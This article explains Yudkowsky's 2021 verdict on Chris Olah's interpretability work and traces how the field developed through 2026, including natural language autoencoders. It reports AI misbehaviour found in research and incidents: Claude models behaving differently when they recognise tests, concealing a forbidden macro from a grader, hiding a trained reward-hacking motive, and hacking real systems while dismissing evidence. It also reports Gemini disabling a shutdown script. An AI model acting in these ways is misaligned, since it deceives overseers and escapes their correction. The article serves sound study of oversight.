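# Yudkowsky's remark "Chris Olah is going to get far too little done far too late"

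## What Yudkowsky said about Chris Olah, and how readers took it

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, said in an online chat that "Chris Olah is going to get far too little done far too late". Two sentences later he called Olah exceptional. Olah is a founder of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts and say what each part computes. It is a branch of interpretability, research that explains an AI model by studying what happens inside it. Yudkowsky was predicting that this research would fall short when it mattered most, at the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's or broader.

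Yudkowsky had by then argued for about two decades that a machine much more intelligent than people would, by default, kill everyone. In 2000 he helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI studies alignment, or how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. For years its researchers relied mainly on mathematics, logic and decision theory, an approach that many people who work with trained models found remote.

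Olah, by contrast, came from the companies that train the models. The podcast page for 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an interview from the summer of 2021, describes him puzzling over systems that do things no programmer knows how to write down. 80,000 Hours credits him with helping to create the DeepDream images at Google Brain and with reverse-engineering CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, at OpenAI. He then moved to Anthropic, which was then a new company with about $100 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes him as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding how the models work inside. Amodei is not a neutral source, but Olah's critics say much the same.

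### Why a network is hard to read, and what Olah had shown by 2021

A neural network is a very long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent an image or text, passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, and produces numbers that represent a label or the next word. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results to produce its activation, which rises when certain inputs occur. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts them at random values and repeatedly adjusts them to make the output slightly less wrong. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2021, has 175 billion weights, and its makers could look up every one and still not know why it wrote a given sentence.

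Labeling a network's neurons one at a time mostly fails, because the network spreads its concepts over combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Neuron 1 on its own then means nothing in particular. Using combinations lets the network represent many concepts with few neurons, but makes it very hard for people to interpret. Ten thousand neurons form almost 50 million pairs, and larger groups add many more combinations.

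Olah's early work used images to study neural networks. In feature visualization, a researcher picks a neuron in an image model, starts with random noise, and adjusts the noise step by step to increase the neuron's activation. The resulting image shows roughly what the neuron responds to. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) lists this technique among the field's most exciting results of the previous five years, along with DeepDream and Activation Atlases, which lay out many activations on a kind of map. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who wrote it, wanted to give other people in AI safety an "Olah hat", a way of seeing the subject as Olah did. So Olah already had admirers among the people Yudkowsky was talking to.

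The 2020 article *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, examined the mechanisms inside InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It proposed that the network's basic units of meaning are "features", such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head, and that weights join these features into "circuits", small mechanisms that a person can follow. In one circuit, a car detector draws on earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights favour windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom, so one can read from them a crude rule for what a car looks like. The article also suggested that different vision models learn many of the same features, which would mean researchers need not start afresh with each new network. It also reported neurons that did not fit a single label, including one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and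 cat legs.

This was real progress on a question that many people had thought hopeless, but it was still far from detecting a model's intentions. InceptionV1 recognises objects and does not make plans. Olah's group published its first major paper on the circuits of language models in December 2021, three months after the chat, and that paper dealt with toy models of at most two layers.

### The chat

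Yudkowsky held the chat in an online room that hid everyone's identity but his. He asked the invitees to say what they actually thought, and promised that neither he nor MIRI would learn who had said what. One participant, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, chose to sign his name. On 11 November 2021, Rob Bensinger and Yudkowsky posted a lightly edited and partly redacted transcript on the AI Alignment Forum as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

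According to the transcript MIRI published, when someone asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were its dictator, his first answer was "I don't know". He saw no way out through hard work alone. He had a few ideas for experiments, which he called stupid, but he wanted to run them in closed projects with people he trusted, and he doubted that Anthropic, which Olah had just joined, had the time or interest to host one.

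The opacity of AI systems came up repeatedly. Omohundro proposed building only systems that come with a mathematical proof of safe behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that the systems people build are giant inscrutable vectors of numbers, and that the theorems one can prove about them have nothing to do with safety. For example, one can't tell what a mind is trying to do from an error bound on a multiplication. Elsewhere he predicted that people would end up facing a lethal model "with no idea how to read what goes on inside its head". Whatever he thought of interpretability's chances, he did think people lacked the understanding of models that it was trying to provide.

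### The passage, sentence by sentence

Yudkowsky made the remark after an anonymous participant asked how he felt about the safety community as a whole and its growth over the past few years. "Very grim", he answered. He thought almost everybody was failing to engage with the hard problems and doing work that would be useless once AI became superintelligent. He blamed the incentive to choose projects that people know will succeed and yield a publishable paper, which he thought ruled out real research from the first step. He then commented on a handful of people by name, including Olah.

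Yudkowsky discussed Olah second, after Paul Christiano, and gave him three sentences. The first, which became famous, predicts that Olah will get far too little done and that it will come far too late. It gives no date, and "late" means late relative to AGI. The dates at the head of MIRI's transcript come from Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, who gave about 85% odds of AGI by 2070 and said he could not rule out its coming within two years. The forecast therefore can't be checked on a set date. Judging it requires comparing what interpretability can do with how close AGI is, and both keep changing.

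The second sentence explains the first and is no longer about Olah personally. Yudkowsky describes what "the current state of transparency", his word for interpretability, will be when people face an AGI that they cannot align. Researchers will be pointing to an "interesting visualized pattern" in the attention of "layer 47", but people will need to know "was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on information from other words while it processes one. It compares a "query" from the current word with a "key" from each of the others, and takes more of the "value" from those that match best. A picture of attention shows which words the model is drawing on.

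The example is a caricature, and partly a guess, since Olah's published circuits at that point came from image models. But it makes a serious point, which is that a researcher can correctly explain where layer 47 gets its information and be no closer to knowing the system's goals. More pictures of the same sort would not obviously help. So "too little" is a complaint about the kind of findings as well as their number, and counting papers or labelled features would not answer it.

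In the third sentence, however, Yudkowsky praised Olah. He said Olah was still trying to do work "on a pathway to anything important at all", and that this made him exceptional in the field.

How much praise is that? The neighbouring verdicts give a scale:

- Christiano, a theorist of alignment, was trying to have foundational ideas. They were all wrong, Yudkowsky said, but hardly anyone else was trying, and with ten more of him something might go right.
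- Stuart Armstrong had done good work on the shutdown problem, the puzzle of designing an AI that lets people switch it off and does not try to influence whether they do. As far as Yudkowsky knew, it was still unsolved.
- Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, had contributed quantilization. An ordinary optimiser picks the single action with the highest expected score. A quantilizer ranks the available actions and picks at random from, say, the top 1%, which makes it less likely to land on some extreme action that scores well for a bad reason.
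- The rest was a "vast desert" of work that he found mostly fake, pointless or predictable.

By that standard Olah did well, since he was one of only four people in the field whom Yudkowsky named with any approval. But Yudkowsky's one conditional hope in the passage, that something might go right, depended on having more Christianos, so he wasn't presenting interpretability as the best hope. He claimed only that Olah's work was leading somewhere, and he expected it to achieve too little before time ran out.

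Someone who reads only the first sentence will probably take it for a dismissal, as if Yudkowsky thought that Olah was wasting his time or was not very good. In the full passage, Yudkowsky says nearly the opposite about Olah's choice of problem. The first sentence also omits his standard, which is whether anybody can tell if an AGI is plotting, so "too little" sounds like a remark about one man's output. Quoting only the praise would also mislead, because it would suggest that he expected the work to succeed.

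Another participant immediately objected that big problems get solved by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that he valued small steps no less than the objector did, but suspected that the objector expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier. He said small steps might add up over decades, but he thought the field would instead end up with many papers about small problems that had never led to solving bigger ones.

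### The argument in the comments

The liveliest dispute in the comments on the transcript was over Yudkowsky's manner. In a self-described rant, a reader who worked on alignment accused Yudkowsky and MIRI of dismissing everyone else's work while their own research bore only indirectly on the problem. The reader objected mainly to their pessimism about "prosaic alignment", the attempt to align AI built with roughly today's methods. The reader wrote that hardly anyone outside the core of MIRI thought this was impossible, and that nobody had given a good argument that it was.

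The critic later apologised for the tone and framing of the comments, calling them needlessly aggressive and uncharitable, but did not withdraw the underlying complaint. The critic said that Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had urged the apology. Another commenter was sorry to see the apology, and argued that Yudkowsky's writing habitually lowers the standing of others by calling their work fake or stressing how far behind they are. The sentence about Olah would support that charge well if quoted alone. It supports the charge less well when read with the rest of the passage, though the phrase "vast desert" could be cited instead.

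The only comment that focused on the remark itself came out of this quarrel. Some participants had been treating Yudkowsky's kind words about particular researchers as proof that he did not look down on the whole field. One reader thought that this went too far, and also separated two claims that the critic had conflated. Calling a line of research impossible is a judgement about the problem, while calling it doomed also depends on how likely anyone is to solve the problem before AGI comes. The reader cited the verdict on Olah as an example of the second claim. In the reader's account, Olah's work was potentially on the way to something important but would probably accomplish "far too little far too late", which is not an unconditional endorsement. That is a fair reading, though the reader softened the remark slightly by adding "probably", and left out the word "done".

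Another commenter tried to explain the quarrel with an analogy. Yudkowsky is like someone worried about ageing who meets people who say they agree with him and propose to treat cancer with radiotherapy. When he tells them that this leaves the core problem untouched, they hear him say that radiotherapy does not work. On this account, the two sides disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is, and less about how good the current techniques are. The critic was not persuaded, and pointed out that people who study ageing use ordinary techniques too. The analogy fits the "desert" better than it fits Olah, who in its terms would be studying ageing itself but would not finish in time to save his patient.

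One of MIRI's defenders guessed at why Yudkowsky thought better of interpretability than of other alignment research. The commenter suspected that MIRI sees alignment as mostly a matter of achieving a certain kind of interpretability in the first AGI systems. If so, its researchers would be interested in attempts to look inside a model and work out what it is ultimately trying to do, and bored by experiments that only test how a model behaves under some reward. This fits the passage well and explains how Yudkowsky could approve of Olah's direction while being so gloomy about his results. But it was only a suspicion, and "a certain kind" leaves room to doubt that Olah's interpretability work was the right kind.

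Readers also discussed Yudkowsky's complaint that most papers taught him nothing he could not have predicted. One agreed, and recalled correctly guessing the outcome of a set of experiments on dividing problems among many people before they were run. Another reviewed a list of published AI papers and found only two whose results had been foreseeable at the start. A few addressed the technical matter directly, one of them with a thought experiment about extracting an inner monologue from a brain. A MIRI defender described the chat as an opening salvo, and longer debates did follow. The last of them, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, came out in March 2022.

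### Later echoes

Few later posts seem to quote the remark. Readers did comment on the chat as a whole, including in a post-length analysis and a reply to it, *Re: Attempted Gears Analysis of AGI Intervention Discussion With Eliezer*. Sceptics of interpretability have tended to cite other texts. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, a long critique from 2023, draws on Yudkowsky's later "list of lethalities", a numbered set of reasons to expect disaster, to argue that catching a deceptive AI by looking inside it is infeasible.

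Writers express this mixture of respect and doubt much more often than they quote Yudkowsky's remark. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes mechanistic interpretability as probably the most broadly respected direction in the field and Olah as its most widely respected researcher, but doubts that the work is getting anywhere near what safety requires. *The limited upside of interpretability* calls him arguably the world's leading expert on interpreting neural networks, but uses his own statement that the elegance of machine learning is that of biology to argue against his programme. The post takes the statement as support for treating large networks like living things, which nobody can predict in fine detail.

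Yudkowsky kept following the field. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to a 2025 book, he describes a demonstration in which researchers asked a language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. It chose 9.11. The researchers looked at which activations were strong as it answered, and found some that it also used for dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Read as dates or verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky started applauding hard as soon as the demonstration ended.

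## Whether researchers can tell what an AI intends

The "interesting visualized pattern" that Yudkowsky imagined in layer 47 is a real kind of chart. It plots a model's attention, which follows the rule

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each query and key. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a score for every pair of words. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors are long, and softmax turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The chart is a grid of these weights.

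Suppose a model has read "Anna lied because she" and is about to choose the next word. If d is 4, the query for "she" might score 8 against the key for "Anna", 4 against "lied", 0 against "because" and 2 against its own key. Dividing by √4 gives 4, 2, 0 and 1. Softmax raises e to each number and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of about 83%, 11%, 2% and 4%. The grid will therefore have a dark square where the row for "she" meets the column for "Anna", and a researcher can correctly report that this part of the model connects the pronoun to Anna.

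The grid leaves out the values, which hold the information the model took from "Anna". It also doesn't show what later layers do with that information, so it can't explain why the model might go on to write "panicked" rather than "could". GPT-3 also produces 9,216 of these grids for every text it processes, one for each of the 96 attention units in each of its 96 layers.

To tell whether an AGI was plotting, researchers would have to find something inside the model that amounts to a goal or a plan, show that it drives the model's behavior, and have some reason to think they hadn't missed another one.

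Finding a relevant concept inside a model can mislead researchers if they don't know what the model uses it for. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each entry will stand for one concept. When the model had tried to give itself extra permissions on the computer it was running on, they found active entries for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing those entries made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using the concepts to hold back, along the lines of "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

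### Reading an inner monologue

One commenter on the 2021 transcript was more hopeful than Yudkowsky and used a thought experiment to explain why. Suppose researchers had the same access to a human brain that they have to a neural network, so they could see every connection and every firing, and had several times the brain's computing power. The commenter guessed that they could extract something like a verbal inner monologue, a stream of text that strongly predicted the person's plans. The method would fail against a skilled meditator who was trying to defeat it, but it would be a start. The commenter thought nobody could do the same with GPT-3, because it had no plans, or with the game-playing program AlphaZero, because it did not use language. Perhaps the early results looked so poor because those models contained nothing readable.

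Five years later, researchers have a tool quite like the one in the thought experiment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn a model's activations into paragraphs of English. The work comes from Anthropic. Its twenty authors include Evan Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 account of Olah's views, but not Olah himself.

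A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, stays frozen. It reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for one word, a long list of numbers called h. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a few short paragraphs about it, called z. The third, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original numbers. Training tries to make the average error as small as possible:

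L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and the double bars denote its distance from h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the correct answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a larger reward when the error is smaller. If its description omits something important about h, the reconstruction will usually be inaccurate, so training favours informative descriptions. Researchers don't have to know beforehand what the activations mean. Earlier verbalizers learned from questions whose answers researchers already had, which limited them to things researchers already knew how to ask about.

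But the text can score well without being true, or even readable. Two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on plain-English summaries. They had another Claude model write these summaries by asking it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also added a penalty that helps keep the text readable.

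They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. So converting activations to English and back still loses 20% to 40% of the variance, and nobody knows what the lost part contains.

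### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

The simplest demonstration uses a rhyme. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the couplet with "rabbit". To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers edited the NLA's text to replace the rabbit with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match, in one case to "a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced muddled output. This is a very small plan, but it did affect what the model wrote.

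Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA descriptions showed that the model had settled on Russian as the user's real first language well before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

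Another case from the audit comes closer to Yudkowsky's question, since it looked like lying. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculating tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text referred to deception only at the moment when the model wrote the answer, not in the words before it. The researchers concluded that the model had already worked out 491, relied on that result, and registered the mismatch without having planned to hide it. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported the conclusion about the earlier calculation, but the conclusion about deception rests on a judgement about where the NLA text mentioned it.

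During training, Mythos Preview was instructed to do a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The model did not mention this in its written reasoning, but according to the NLA descriptions of its activations, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work. If the descriptions are right, reading the activations exposed a deceptive plan on a very small scale.

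The largest set of results concerns whether models recognise when they are being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

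*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, reports that the descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of another test, for destructive actions while coding. Claude did not mention a test in any of those runs. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

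No one can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with tests, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests tended to lower it. This is decent evidence that the method detects something real. The percentages mean less, because the researchers sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response if even one description mentioned a test. In the blackmail test, the method caught fewer cases than reading what the model wrote.

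### A model with a planted motive

A harder test is to see whether investigators can uncover a model's secret. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was to give higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal its reason for doing so. An AI agent acted as the auditor, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in its scoring.

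Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to show one of its odd habits, read the NLA's descriptions, and found the habit identified there as a known bias of reward models.

Reading a hidden motive out of a model's activations would have seemed remarkable in 2021, but the auditors with NLAs failed at least 85% of the time, on a model that did have such a motive. They also had help that an investigator of an unknown model would lack, because the researchers had trained this NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias. When the researchers tried a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions included individual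 quirks but not the motive behind them. An investigator who chose that layer could have read accurate descriptions without discovering the motive.

### How far to trust the text

The main weakness of NLAs is that training rewards good reconstruction and only indirectly rewards accurate descriptions. The verbalizer is a whole language model and can make its own inferences, so it might describe a thought the target never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence.

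The researchers checked for a private code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. False statements are a bigger problem. Given a passage on Korean history, the NLA named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

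These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text itself. A claim that the model is planning to mislead its grader can't be checked this way. The rules of thumb may also apply to such claims, but the Korean passage can't show that they do.

Astral Codex Ten raises another worry about verbalizers, which is that a copy of a model might also lie when asked whether the model is plotting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer. Training rewards the verbalizer for putting as much of the activation as it can into words, so they say it may report honestly even where the target would lie. They also suspect that a model might be unable to put some of what it contains into words. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour, for instance, might be invisible to an NLA and still show up with other methods.

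An NLA generates about 500 tokens, or word-pieces, for each activation it describes, which takes so much computation that it becomes impractical on transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens. An AI agent's transcript can pass that length early in a job. The evidence so far also comes from Anthropic, which built both the method and the Claude models. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can at least check the technique.

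### When the question came up for real

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic said at the time that the models seemed to have believed their targets were part of a simulation. It based this on their chains of thought (the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts), where they repeatedly called the internet simulated.

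In September Anthropic withdrew this claim. Its fuller assessment concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the question was whether the model knew it was attacking real systems. This is about as close as anyone has come to asking Yudkowsky's question about an actual event.

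The researchers used NLAs together with a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. When both tools pointed to the same concept, the researchers treated the agreement as meaningful evidence that the concept was present. The results "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements did not match its internal state or expressed more confidence than it had, and that a second model, an internal research model, had explained away evidence to carry on with its task.

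Experiments on behaviour gave clearer results. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the plan only when told outright in a message that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

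Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and instead diagnosed biased reasoning and recklessness. Although the models' own words had misled the company in July, it still put the most trust in their chains of thought and their answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less certain about the interpretability results.

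Yudkowsky expected researchers to have pictures that did not even bear on what an AI intends. Researchers now have tools that do, and on small matters such as a rhyme or a forbidden macro, they can get specific and partly checkable answers. In the Mythos 5 case, however, what those tools could contribute was still "too little."

### Yudkowsky's own test

Yudkowsky has set the field a test through a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts. Bettors in *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful…* predict whether anyone will find a pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky chose 2006, somewhat arbitrarily, to represent the time before deep learning.

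His example of what would not count is a paper on the Eiffel Tower. Researchers claimed to have found where the language model GPT-J stored the fact that the tower is in France, and by changing the model at that spot they made it act as if the tower were in Rome. It could even give directions there from Berlin. Yudkowsky objects that the pioneers of AI could have written the same fact into a program as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). How the model composes the directions would be more interesting, but the paper did not explain that. He also rules out map coordinates and the statistical methods of 2006, even if researchers found that a model had invented them unaided. None of those techniques enabled a computer to make up a good joke or hold a realistic conversation. Language models can do both, so they presumably contain something new, and he wants to know whether anybody can read any of it.

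The market's test is different from knowing whether an AGI is plotting. Programs that made plans existed long before 2006, so the market might still resolve to "no" even if researchers caught a model planning to kill people. The rabbit rhyme probably fails the test for the same reason. NLAs are also poorly suited to it, since they describe what a model represents at a given moment, not the procedure it is following.

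The rules explicitly leave the outcome to Yudkowsky's personal judgement, so the price of 26% in May 2026 partly reflected what bettors thought would impress him.

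## Whether interpretability can arrive in time

A few lines after his verdict on Olah, Yudkowsky explained why he expected the whole field to be late. In MIRI's transcript, he compared the skill at alignment that people would gain "over the next N years" with the AGI that would arrive at the end of them. At 2021's rates of progress, he thought, everybody would then die very quickly. He left N open, so his argument is about whether alignment or AGI comes first and does not forecast a year. He also doubted that more money would change the outcome, because he thought it mostly bought more low-quality work.

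The deadline for interpretability is somewhat after AGI arrives. A careful developer could build an AGI, decline to run it at full power, and study it until a less careful competitor caught up, which Yudkowsky expected "3 months or 2 years later". In the scenario he sketched, DeepMind got there first and somebody else followed about a year later. Within another couple of years the technology was reaching Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another, and he couldn't see how the world would survive that. If researchers kept publishing until AGI was built, the lead would be only about three months, because outsiders would already have nearly everything they needed. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up for status whenever they publish.

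So interpretability arrives in time if

date when it is good enough ≤ date of AGI + lead time

where the lead time is how long the first developer has before a competitor builds AGI too. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that AGI is 8 years away, the lead is 2 years, and interpretability needs 12 more years of work at today's pace. The outcome then depends on what AI itself speeds up. In this table, any work that AI helps with goes twice as fast from year 4.

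| What AI speeds up | AGI arrives | Deadline | Interpretability is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years late |
| Interpretability | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 8 | 2 years early |
| Interpretability and AGI | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 8 | Exactly on time |
| Interpretability, AGI and the competitor | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | 1 year late |

In year 4, the interpretability researchers have 8 years of work left, which AI cuts to 4. The AGI developers have 4 years left, which AI cuts to 2. But a competitor with the same AI tools would also catch up twice as fast, so the developers' lead would shrink to 1 year. If AI speeds everybody up equally, interpretability still arrives late, but by less. To meet the deadline, interpretability has to speed up more than AGI development does, or the lead has to grow, or researchers have to get by with understanding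 less.

### A race with dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and gave Anthropic's goal as reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as soon as 2026 or 2027.

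On those figures, the scan could easily be late. If AGI came in 2027 and the first developer had a two-year lead, the deadline would be 2029, a year before the earliest date in Amodei's range. Amodei worried about this, and part of his answer was to lengthen the lead. He argued that export controls on chips could put democracies one or two years ahead of China, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability before going further. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

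Amodei also gave a rough idea of how much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, researchers had found about 3% at most. He did not think the race was all or nothing, since each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems. That is true of ordinary faults, but it is less reassuring on Yudkowsky's question, because an AGI that was plotting would need to hide only one plot.

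As of December 2026, Anthropic's 2027 target date is near, but the tools do not seem close to meeting the goal, because auditors usually missed a planted motive even with NLAs. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply prompted by Amodei's essay, disputes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author previously believed that it was.

### Two teams change course

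On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (first listed author Neel Nanda) says the team now picks practical problems that matter for AGI going well and measures its progress on tasks with a clear result.

One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had worked on for much of 2024. The team made the autoencoders' reconstructions of a model's activations more accurate but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. Its prediction that detectors built from autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. Complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". The autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away, and when researchers disabled one part of a network, other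 parts often compensated, which obscured what the disabled part had done. Another reason was that models now worked as agents, using tools and reasoning at length, and most existing techniques were poorly suited to that.

The team had also seen a simple method succeed at Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic made a "steering vector" from the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts. The vector roughly represented "this is a test", and when the researchers subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair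 of prompts.

Google DeepMind's team also took timing into account. It was unsure when AGI would come, but thought it likely enough within 2 to 5 years to especially value work that would be useful by then. Even if it had expected AGI in 20 years, it would not have gone back to the old programme, because it thought research with frequent tests makes faster progress.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused on a long-term plan to fully understand the mechanisms of networks. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic science on how models think and generalise. One reason was that AI systems had begun to misbehave in ways that needed investigating, including hacking real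 people's systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey's other main reason was that chains of thought are revealing less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought had worked surprisingly well. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had used it to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or let the shutdown happen. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. If a model does more of its thinking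 silently, this kind of check becomes less useful and researchers have to rely more on interpretability, which then has to improve further to be "good enough" even as the deadline approaches.

### Giving up or getting useful?

One reading of these changes is that Yudkowsky was right, and the researchers have conceded that full understanding will come too late. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's long attachment to the approach partly on a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably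 understanding what AIs are thinking. By then the field had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. In the post, the Google DeepMind team asks whether it is just giving up and answers "Maybe?", explaining that it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering but not on its goal of making AGI go well.

The teams may instead have changed course because their tools had become useful. In 2021 no one could have used a model's activations to rescue a safety test, and no model had misbehaved in a way that called for a forensic investigation of its thoughts. One commenter, replying to the complaint about giving up, thought that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest steps like these. Yudkowsky had the same disagreement with a participant in his chat, and neither exchange settled it.

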